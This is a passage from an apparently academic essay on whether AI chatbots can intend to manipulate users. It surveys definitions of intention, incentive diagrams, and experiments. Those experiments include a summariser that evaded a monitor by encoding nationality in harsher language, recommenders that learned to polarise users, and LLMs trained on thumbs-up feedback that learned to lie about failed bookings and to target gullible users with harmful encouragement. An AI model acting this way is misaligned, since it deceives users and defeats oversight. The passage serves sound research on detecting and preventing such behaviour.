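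His own view is harder to apply than the argument from regulation suggests because, as he acknowledges, functions are no more visible than intentions. Nobody can tell from a transcript whether praise is there because it works, and the sentence "you promised to give it to me" could be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation about a borrowed ladder. To find out, someone has to examine how the behaviour arose. Under Tarsney's definition, the regulator doesn't have to do this, but does have to judge what users would have endorsed.

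Usefulness also has limits as a reason for choosing a concept. Klenk imagines an AI system that gradually persuades its users that hidden influence and induced mistakes are legitimate ways to persuade people. We shouldn't change our concept of manipulation to match theirs, even if the new concept worked smoothly. If that is right, something other than convenience and public opinion determines what manipulation is.

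The most serious reply to the regulatory argument is that a concept without intention leaves out what makes manipulation a wrong done by one person to another. Renzo's Kantian account identifies this wrong as making a person's own capacity for choice serve the manipulator's ends. Renzo applies the account even to someone who manipulates a person for her own good, because he has made her good his project and hasn't left it to her whether and how to pursue it. Only something with ends can use a person in this way. Ruth can make this complaint against the company in version D. If version B's chatbot has no ends, she can complain that it harmed her and that the company was negligent, but not that it used her.

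A regulator also doesn't need the word "manipulation" to act, just as it can ban toasters that catch fire without claiming that anyone intended the fires. Klenk suggests that there may be moral reasons to call some applications manipulative, since the label brings public scrutiny, but it does so largely because using it accuses somebody. If the label came to cover habits that nobody chose or noticed, it would presumably lose some of its force as an accusation, and version D would begin to sound no worse than version B.

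Still, "it harmed her" is too vague a description of version B. The toaster burns people without influencing their judgement, whereas the chatbot praised Ruth because this kind of praise had worked on people like her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several compromises that would let us express this difference. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. Others require intention in the central cases but allow that machines can manipulate in a looser sense. We could also attribute the manipulation to the designers without requiring that they intended it, so that a system is manipulative if they took too little care to prevent it.

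The looser sense, limited by the explanatory condition, seems to fit version B best. It distinguishes the trained habit from the unlucky draw, which Tarsney's definition can't do, and the maths tutor doesn't count as manipulative under it. If manipulation depended entirely on the designers' lack of care, an equally flattering chatbot whose makers had been careful but unlucky would not be manipulative, which is odd. In the looser sense, the behaviour in version B is manipulative, but nobody manipulated Ruth unless the company's part in it was worse than described. The argument that machines cannot manipulate can then succeed only for the strict sense, and even there it needs its third premise. Version C, where the praise was a means to a good rating, is the strongest challenge to that premise.

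## When an AI system can be said to intend an effect on its user

In version C, the chatbot worked out that praise would earn a good rating from Ruth, and it praised her plan for that reason. A chatbot like that has an aim, so the claim that machines have no intentions would be false. But the story stipulates what went on in the system. With a real chatbot, someone has to decide what would count as finding that out, and then do it.

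Researchers mostly define intention in AI systems by tests of what the system predicts and prefers, or of what it would do if its replies had different effects. System intent, in this sense, means that a system chooses a behaviour because of an effect it predicts. This definition does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

### Why the tests leave consciousness out

Courts have long inferred intent from outward evidence. The trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English criminal case, told the jury that they couldn't open up a man's head and see his intent, and would have to judge it by his words, his acts and the circumstances. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes the judge and argues that intent doesn't require a human brain, giving the examples of companies, which can commit crimes, and New Caledonian crows, which make hooks out of wire. Companies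 are the weaker example because they consist of people with intentions, an objection that Ashton anticipates. The crows are a better example because we can see what the hook is for without a theory of crow consciousness.

Whether an AI system intends an effect also matters for choosing a fix, even if the system has no experiences. Two chatbots may praise a user in identical words and need different fixes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) sets aside sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In the paper's view, developers can measure sycophancy and probably train it away. A system that deceives people strategically might notice the measurement and work around it.

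*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It argues, in part, against relying on a theory that a model's words refer to things because the model produces them through a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if the theory is true, it leaves open whether the model does the mapping intentionally. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to infer that a model has an aim because it talks fluently about aims. But it is not an objection to testing whether the praise depended on its predicted effect. Anyone who reserves the word "intention" for conscious beings can call the result something else, and versions B and C will still differ.

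### The definitions

Carroll and colleagues give the loosest definition, which says that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some ...". They want to separate chance behaviour from a systematic pattern directed at an outcome, but they admit that nobody agrees on what it takes to understand a system in this way. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommend the definition to regulators and take it to concern only behaviour, not the computation behind it.

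Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) are far more exact in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They start from the agent's probabilities about how the world works and a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it, and then define three things.

- An agent intended an *action* if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and no alternative had a higher expected utility.
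- An agent intends to *affect* something by an action if fixing that thing at the value the action would give it makes some alternative at least as good. Several things may have to be fixed together, but the set must contain nothing superfluous.
- An agent intends to *bring about* a particular result if it intends to affect the thing in question, thinks the result possible, and expects no other possible result to be better.

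The alternatives come from a "reference set" that the modeller chooses. It often contains only the option of doing nothing.

Ashton takes his conditions from criminal law. A system directly intends a result if it meets all four:

- *Free agency*: it could have chosen a different action.
- *Knowledge*: it can observe or infer the result.
- *Foreseeable causality*: by its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
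- *Aim*: it aims at the result or desires it, or else it had other actions available that, by its own estimate, were less likely to cause it.

An agent can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to hit. An agent also intends the necessary means to its ends, as an English court decided in the case of a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. Ashton adds oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent thinks are almost certain. For example, someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money obliquely intends the deaths of the passengers.

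*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents rather than intentions. It describes an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if those actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand one 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way 25% of the time. It gets the cheese 70% of the time if it sets off to the right and 30% if it sets off to the left. If someone reverses the odds and the mouse learns of it, the mouse will set off to the left. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as any agent could, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

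The last definition, from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Under this definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were sure of getting it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car would be destroyed without it.

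### Praise at 0.8, criticism at 0.6

Suppose a chatbot can either praise Ruth's plan or criticise it. It predicts a rating of 0.8 for praise and 0.6 for criticism, and chooses only on that basis, so it praises the plan. Now suppose somebody guarantees that criticism will earn 0.8 too. Roughly speaking, a system was praising the plan for the rating if it now stops, but not if it continues.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the chatbot intended the rating if praising is no better than criticising with the rating fixed. Both have a value of 0.8, so it did intend the rating. It also intended to affect the rating under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

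Guaranteeing criticism the same 0.8 as praise creates a tie, so a system that cares only about ratings has no reason either to keep praising or to stop. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with the definition under two assumptions. The system must always do the best thing available under every such change, and it must drop its original behaviour whenever that behaviour is no longer strictly better. An experimenter who doubts the second assumption could break the tie by guaranteeing criticism 0.81, but the extra 0.01 might itself induce a system that had hardly cared about ratings before to switch.

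A system may also have more than one reason for what it does. Suppose the chatbot values a cheerful conversation at 0.1 on top of the rating, so that praise is worth 0.9 and criticism 0.6. If the rating is guaranteed, criticism rises to 0.8 and the chatbot still praises. It therefore fails the simple test even though the rating was its main reason, because the test shows only that the rating wasn't its whole reason. Guaranteeing the cheerfulness alone raises criticism to 0.7, while guaranteeing both raises it to 0.9 and removes the advantage of praise. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that removes the advantage when guaranteed together, and no smaller part of that set would do so.

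So far we have applied the test only to Ruth's rating. To test whether the chatbot intended an effect on Ruth herself, we hold that effect fixed and see whether the chatbot would still have reason to praise her plan. Suppose her rating depends on whether she ends the conversation believing that the plan is good. If she were bound to believe this whatever the chatbot wrote, criticism would also earn 0.8, and the chatbot would have no reason to prefer praise. It therefore intended her false belief, as a means to the rating. If instead she were going to resign whatever the chatbot wrote, criticism would still earn 0.6 and the chatbot would still praise the plan, so it did not intend her resignation, although it caused it.

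On Ashton's definitions, however, a chatbot that was almost certain Ruth would resign obliquely intended her resignation. The second half of his aim condition seems to make the resignation directly intended if the chatbot could foresee it at all, because criticism was less likely to make her resign. By the same reasoning, a dental patient directly intends the pain of having a tooth out, although Ashton classes that pain as obliquely intended. He defends the condition by saying it reflects how courts infer that a man who fired a gun at someone's head meant to hurt him. That is a reasonable way to infer an aim, but defining aims this way erases the distinction between aims and side effects that oblique intent was supposed to draw.

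The other definitions have a different weakness, in that their results depend on how the modeller describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with an example in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the death. If the model contains only the death, that person intended the death. A modeller could likewise treat "Ruth feels encouraged" and "Ruth is misled" as two events or one. A chatbot that needs only her encouragement for its rating intends to mislead her if they are modelled as one event, but not if they are modelled as two.

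### Where the definitions part over versions B and C

| Definition | B: habit | C: means |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Unclear: the pattern is systematic, but perhaps without planning | Intended |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Depends on the utility function the modeller supplies | Intended |
| Ashton | Only if training left the system with some estimate of the effect | Intended |
| Kenton and colleagues | The finished chatbot is generally not an agent, but its training process is | An agent, if it would adapt to different ratings |
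| Ward and colleagues | Not intended, if the praise continues when criticism is as well rated | Intended |

Nobody has much trouble with version C, because the story supplies everything the definitions ask for. The disagreement is about version B.

Ward and colleagues' test gives the clearest result. If the chatbot in version B learned that Ruth would give the same rating whatever it wrote, it would keep praising. They find the same pattern in a system trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far right of each level. When experimenters put a coin in front of the system, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It had always collected the coin in training, but that was not its reason for running. Systems trained with coins in varied places did go after them.

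Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether something is an agent depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A thermostat won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, training on different ratings would have produced a different chatbot, and the explanatory condition relies on this fact about a system's history. But the finished chatbot will not adapt, and it would be a mistake to attribute the aim of the whole process to the chatbot alone.

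Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula cannot settle version B until someone supplies the utility function. If a modeller assumes that the chatbot wants high ratings, because training rewarded them, then under the formula the chatbot intends to get them. The formula does not test whether the chatbot actually has that preference. Ashton's conditions raise a similar uncertainty because they refer to the system's own estimate of what its actions will cause, and a habit need not include such an estimate. Yet Ashton also holds that some systems plan implicitly without an explicit model of the future, because they have already learned from past rewards which situations are worth reaching.

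Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also disagree with Ward and colleagues about which results a system intends. Suppose a video service is designed to get people to watch, and one viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as a great deal of watching. The service can't make him fall asleep, but his doing so gives it the best possible result, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's third definition this is the only watching the service intends. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes this result, surely correctly, because the service's choice of video doesn't affect whether he falls asleep.

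A scale of deception that Smith and colleagues adapt from research on animal behaviour illustrates the difference between B and C. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs acts on a view of what his opponent will think. If the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned response rather than a view of what the owner thinks.

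In the equivalent case for a chatbot, a user distrusts compliments and rates blunt replies highest. The version B chatbot would compliment her anyway, while the version C chatbot would become blunt or find a compliment that sounded blunt.

It is often hard to say in advance whether a system intends an effect. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second model that made the decisions. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. This could have been a plan to conceal something or a reflex to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues guess it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they don't think the outcome alone can show which it was.

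### Trying the test on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Since nobody could inspect its utility function, they changed the prompt so that some outcome was already certain, and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed.

In one conversation, a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he said an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, provided he had no allergy. Ward and colleagues take this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

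GPT-4 was also instructed to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. In another version, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", so it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

The heart attack case is weaker evidence of intention than it looks. GPT-4's training data presumably included a great deal of medical advice, some written for people who had called an ambulance and some for people who hadn't. Switching between two stock answers would produce the same change without any intention. The game with the monkey is better evidence, because probably no one had ever written down what to do in it. In general, the stranger the change in circumstances, the harder it is to explain the adaptation as a second stock answer.

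In a third experiment, the test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, because it stopped helping once he already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or the name may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that he knew how to make C-4.

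The rating test has the same flaw. A user who says she will give top marks whatever the answer sounds like someone who wants the truth. A chatbot that then becomes frank may be responding to that, and may never have been aiming for high marks.

### Objections to ascribing intent

Most of the definitions depend on what the system wants and expects, but a language model contains no list of either. Carroll and colleagues make this point about both Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and Ashton's. Ashton is more hopeful because people can inspect an algorithm directly, unlike a defendant's mind, but he concedes that many algorithms never explicitly predict the results of what they do. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test avoids the problem by looking only at how the system adapts, but almost anything that adapts can pass. They respond that the result deserves more weight the more closely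 the system resembles an agent that reliably does what is best for its goals. They argue that GPT-4 approximately fits this description, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far any language model does.

**Playing a character.** In the banana game, GPT-4 was following an instruction and may only have been playing someone who wants to hear a certain word. Smith and colleagues raise this problem about much of the research on AI deception. Models rarely deceived anyone in their usual role of honest assistant, so researchers often placed them in a fictional scenario that encouraged deception. This makes it unclear whether the model tried to deceive or took the scenario as a request to play a part.

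Someone playing a character intends an effect on another person if he adjusts his performance to produce it. An actor who plays a swindler on stage doesn't intend to get the heroine's purse, since he would speak the same lines if she had left it in his dressing room. But a party guest who plays a swindler, and adapts his patter to a woman's doubts until she really hands over her purse, does intend to get it. The same test applies to a chatbot told to play an adoring friend. If it praises a user just as warmly when she is already convinced as when she wavers, it may only be playing its part. If it praises her less once she is convinced and more when her doubts return, it is trying to convince her.

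The objection still matters for prediction. An aim that belongs to a role may disappear when the instruction that set up the role is removed, so testing a model as the adoring friend tells us little about how it will behave when doing somebody's accounts. Smith and colleagues add that a prompt can sometimes change what the model appears to believe. If Ruth had written that a logistics firm had checked her figures, the chatbot might have taken the plan to be sound, in which case its praise would have been sincere but mistaken.

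**Stated reasons may not be the cause of a reply.** Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to print its internal reasoning in the banana game with the monkey, it wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first. Such statements don't establish what a model intends, because a model can give plausible reasons that did not produce its reply. The habitual flatterer of version B might write that encouragement will help Ruth to grow, or even that praise will get a good rating, having read that this is why people flatter. The version C chatbot could write three paragraphs about the originality of the plan and never mention the rating. Joan, who gives her neglectful relatives extravagant presents, would also give a sincere but uninformative account of her motives.

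An experimenter can treat the stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by deleting the sentence about ratings from the reasoning, or replacing it with one saying that this user prefers frankness, and letting the model continue from there. If the reply doesn't change, the sentence probably didn't affect it, although the model might have made the same calculation elsewhere without writing it down. Smith and colleagues think that labelling examples of deception by the model's written reasoning is sound for the models of late 2025, but doubt that it will be a complete solution for later ones.

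**Foreign concepts.** A system's concepts may differ from ours. Carroll and colleagues point out that its planning might then not look like planning to change somebody's mind, even if it has that effect. Research on games offers some encouraging evidence that systems can represent things as we do. Researchers have found activity inside game-playing systems that corresponds to the state of the flag in capture-the-flag, and signs that language models trained on records of a board game keep track of the board. But "Ruth is flattered" has no agreed boundaries like those of the squares on a board.

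Behavioural tests partly avoid this problem, because an experimenter can fix a rating without knowing how the system represents it. Ward and colleagues discuss an old philosophical example that illustrates why they don't avoid it entirely. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. An observer who knew only that Louis wanted his uncle dead and that the pedestrian was his uncle would wrongly conclude that Louis hit him on purpose. The C-4 experiment may have failed for the same reason.

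Suppose a system that is still learning tries out replies at random and produces a flattering one, which happens to be the best-rated option. The system intended this action under the first of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions, because it performed the action and had alternatives, none of which was better. Carroll and colleagues think it more natural to call such behaviour accidental, and Ashton doubts that a system exploring to see what happens can intend the results.

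Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a climber thinks of letting go of the rope that holds his companion and is so upset by the thought that he lets go by accident. They say that he didn't intend it because he had no alternative at that moment. The same reasoning would wrongly excuse version C's chatbot, which also composes its replies by random draws. It is better to ascribe the intention to the policy, which sets the odds of each reply, as Ward and colleagues do. The policy in version A makes frankness very likely and the one in version C makes praise very likely, but the odds change with the ratings only in version C. A single reply can be intended, like the assassin's long shot, but it is poor evidence of an intention, so an experimenter has to run the same conversation many times to see this difference.

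### What a model has to know about its user

The version C chatbot must be able to predict, to some extent, how Ruth will react. Version C would be purely hypothetical if models never represented what users believe and feel, or never used those representations to choose a reply. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was some evidence that language models infer the hidden states of the people who wrote their training texts, but that other researchers disputed it.

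*DialToM* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, about what speakers in a conversation believe, want, intend, feel and know, and whether they trust the other party. A model that answers these questions well can work out a person's state of mind when asked, but it may not do so unasked, and its ordinary replies may not depend on the result.

*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) is about training models with simulated users. Its prompt gives the assistant a record of the user's current memories, thoughts and feelings, and tells it to adapt the reply to the user's emotional state. A model trained on the resulting conversations might learn to estimate the user's mental state without such a record and act on the estimate. Or it might learn only a sympathetic manner, which would make it another example of version B.

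More direct evidence would come from inside the model. A researcher would have to find internal activity that tracks how hopeful Ruth is, change it without changing her words, and see whether the reply changes. Quizzing the model about mental states or describing a mental state in the prompt cannot replace that experiment.

The *Mind2Dialogue* prompt also tells the assistant to consider what would help with the user's long-term goals, rather than just cater to her preferences. An assistant that did this well would have full system intent, though hardly anyone would call it manipulative. For example, it would predict how Ruth would take the news about the postage and choose wording that let her hear it without giving up on running a business.

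## Influence that training produces without anyone choosing it

In version B, training produced a chatbot that flatters people, although the company never asked for one. An influence that nobody at the developer chose can arise by chance, because the model imitates human writing, or because training rewarded it.

Carroll and colleagues point out that even a system with random parameters could be as manipulative as possible, though this is extremely unlikely. Small flukes are more common. If a chatbot praises one hopeless plan in a thousand, and a million people a day ask about such plans, it misleads a thousand of them. But training does not make these flukes more frequent, and they happen to gullible and sceptical users alike.

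Learning to imitate human writing gives a model a steady influence on its users. It may flatter a hopeful user because people usually flatter hopeful friends. Training on ratings can increase this influence beyond what imitation would produce, because it makes whatever earns high ratings more frequent, including tactics that were rare in the training text.

Successful imitation lowers the loss, so imitation also involves a training incentive. Carroll and colleagues therefore think that looking for incentives requires examining the whole training set-up, including the data, and not just the objective. They expect incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

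### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Researchers often study incentives with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows show what can affect what. It has a decision node for each choice the system makes, a utility node for each reward it receives, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. In a diagram of Ruth's conversation, one arrow would run from the chatbot's reply to her opinion of her plan, and another from her opinion to the rating she gives. A third would run directly from the reply to the rating, because she may also judge the reply on its merits.

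A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it can change its reward by influencing that variable. To test for one, we start from an optimal policy, meaning one that maximizes the system's expected reward. We then set the variable to the value it would have had under some other action, and change nothing else directly. If the expected reward changes no matter which optimal policy we started from, the system has an incentive to control the variable. This requires a path in the diagram from the decision to the reward that passes through the variable, such as the path from the reply through Ruth's opinion to her rating.

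A path shows only that an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that for any such path, at least one situation that fits the diagram contains an incentive, but others may not. For example, if Ruth gave every reply four stars, whatever she thought of her plan, the same diagram could still describe her conversation, but the chatbot would gain nothing by changing her opinion.

A system may have an incentive without having learned to act on it. Similarly, a shop that never counts its takings gives all its cashiers an incentive to steal, though some never would. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "pursued" if the learner does it.

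An incentive also does not establish that a system has intent. Ward and colleagues explain that intention concerns a system's reasons for choosing its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over something. The flattering habit in version B may exist because of an incentive, although the finished chatbot no longer responds to that incentive.

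### A conversation with two turns

Suppose a chatbot replies twice to the same user, and she rates each reply. She gives an honest reply 0.6. She gives flattery only 0.5 at first, because she partly recognizes it, but it makes her dependent on the chatbot, and a dependent user gives the next reply 0.9 regardless of its content.

If training counts only the current rating, honesty scores higher, at 0.6 to 0.5. If training adds up both ratings, flattery totals 1.4 and honesty 1.2, so the best policy is to flatter her first. Flattery lowers the first rating by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.3, so it scores higher overall whenever the second rating counts for more than a third as much as the first. If the dependence lasted through the tenth turn, one flattering reply at the start would lead to a total of 8.6, compared with 6.0 for honesty throughout.

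To test for the incentive, we keep the flattering first reply but calculate the second rating as if the user were in the state an honest reply would have left her in. The second rating then drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and the total reward falls from 1.4 to 1.1. Because the reward changes, there is an incentive to control her dependence.

| First reply | First rating | Second rating | Total | Total if her state had not changed |
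|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The last column also suggests a remedy, which is to train on its totals. Honesty would then score 1.2 and flattery 1.1. Flattery would still make her dependent, but the system would not be rewarded for it.

### Giving the system no credit for changing people

This remedy is an example of a path-specific objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops such objectives for what it calls delicate states. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately changing it can easily do damage. Political beliefs might be one, since few people would want an engineer to write down which beliefs a system should reward. The designer avoids this by rewarding the system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate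 state.

The paper illustrates the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a man is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, the agent's calculations treat him as still standing there whatever the agent does, so pushing him gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the agent does take the short path. Similarly, the chatbot in the two-turn example would stop making users dependent, but would still collect the 0.9 from a user who had become dependent for some other reason.

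To use the method, a designer has to estimate what the delicate state would have been without the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default policy that the designer trusts, applying a rule for how the state normally changes, or, most crudely, freezing the state at its current value. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that freezing the state would serve people badly when their interests change on their own. For example, someone who becomes interested in politics would keep getting the articles that suited her before.

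Removing an incentive to change people is different from rewarding the system for keeping them as they are. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer removing the incentive, because people ought to be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments. But a system with no incentive to change people may still do so as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated news readers who became more interested in whatever topics they were shown. The method slowed the drift in the readers' interests without meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations produced some.

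The method also doesn't prevent flattery that is rewarded immediately. If the first flattering reply had scored 0.7, flattery would still have the higher total, 1.3 to 1.2, even with the user's later state held fixed. The designer could declare the user's immediate pleasure delicate too, but it would then be hard to say what the user's rating should measure.

Tutoring is a worse problem, because a pupil pays a tutor to change what he understands. Suppose a program can either do a boy's fractions homework, which he rates at 0.6 a session, or explain the method, which he finds tedious and rates at 0.4. Once he understands fractions, he rates the next session at 0.9. Explaining scores 1.3 over two sessions and doing the homework scores 1.2, so a program that maximises his total rating over both sessions will explain the method. If the designer treats his understanding as delicate, the second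 session counts as though he had learned nothing. Explaining then scores only 1.0, so the program does his homework.

The tutor's calculation has the same form as the flatterer's, and it doesn't show that understanding is good for the pupil or that dependence is bad for the user. A designer can classify dependence as delicate and leave understanding out, but then needs a model that separates the two, and good explanations may also make a pupil rely on his tutor. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that designers must draw the causal diagram, measure psychological states that are hard to observe, and make a complicated ethical decision about what is delicate. In tutoring or therapy, making that decision requires answering most of the original question of which influences are acceptable.

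### Recommenders that learn to change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees next. They tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm would discover, without being told, that it could increase later engagement by changing people's opinions or preferences. They call changing users for this purpose "user tampering."

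In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender showed a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for each click. One of the five kinds of user, "strong left", began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more attached to their own side, an effect the researchers based loosely on social media research. They capped the chance of a click at 75%.

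The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. It learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what she liked. It then showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked on, and spent the second half showing her left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it showed mostly left-wing articles first and right-wing ones afterwards. It gave centrists what they already liked, because the simulation had no way to polarise them.

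This increased total clicks. Showing a strong-left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 of a click on average, but once she has reached the cap, every left-wing article gets 0.35 more clicks than it did at the start. The recommender had no direct information about opinions, only counts of how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this recommender with a simple program that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. The simple program earned similar rewards, so tampering brought little extra engagement. The recommender still learned to tamper each time they retrained it. Some of the simple program's random choices would also have polarised people, so it wasn't a completely harmless baseline.

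The simulation shows that an incentive of this kind can be enough for a standard method to learn to tamper with users, but not how far real recommenders polarise real people, because they built the polarising effect into it. Under their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where articles couldn't change people. This definition compares two training histories, so meeting it doesn't show that the system intends to tamper.

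### Incentives that return through retraining

Krueger and colleagues found that training the chatbot on one turn at a time, the simple precaution the two-turn example seems to suggest, can fail if something outside the training also selects among systems.

In one of their tests, a system plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, just as flattery in the two-turn example lowers reward slightly now and raises it later. They trained the system to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate. If it did, that would be evidence that it had begun to give up current reward for future reward.

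Systems trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many systems learn side by side and copies of the best-performing fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate. Each still learned from one round at a time, but those that happened to cooperate performed better and so were more likely to be copied.

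A company could unknowingly train a chatbot to influence its users. Suppose it trains several versions on single replies and each month keeps the one with the most satisfied returning users. By then, a version that happens to flatter will have dependent users who rate it 0.9, while the honest version's users still rate it 0.6. The monthly choice therefore brings back the incentive to make users dependent, which training on single replies had hidden.

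Some runs failed the test even without this outer round of selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning system that was supposed to ignore the future kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It learned from its own recent behaviour, and when it cooperated it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation seemed to bring an immediate reward. Anyone who trains on ratings from regular users could make the same mistake, since users who rate a flattering response may already be dependent because of earlier flattery.

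Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender and found that population-based training made users' interests change faster and further. This happened only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60%, so weak systems may not show a problem that stronger ones will have. Moving the systems between separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked well in the simple tests but not for the recommender. Farquhar and colleagues later found that this remedy slowed the change in users' interests at first but also made the recommender more accurate and led to more change in the end.

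### Training a chatbot on thumbs up

A chatbot can influence its users in many more ways than a program that chooses between three news sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They mainly used a small Llama 3 model from Meta that had already received safety training and, with few exceptions, behaved acceptably at the start.

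They tested four kinds of conversation:

- In *therapy talk*, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In *booking assistance*, the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.
- In *action advice*, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
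- In *political questions*, users rewarded agreement. The model already agreed with them a good deal and learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The action-advice conversations closely resemble the two-turn example, because the reward came from how the advice affected the user between replies. The therapy-talk conversations had only one turn, which confirms that training on one turn at a time does not protect against harmful behaviour when users immediately reward a bad answer.

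Not everyone in therapy rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them harmfully, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but the result held without that hint. Presumably the model could use any clue that reliably separated the two groups.

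This result makes it harder to explain the behaviour as a general habit of flattery. A chatbot that flatters everyone gets poor ratings from users who want frank advice, so training pushes it to flatter selectively. This selectivity might still be a learned response to certain cues, so it doesn't by itself establish system intent.

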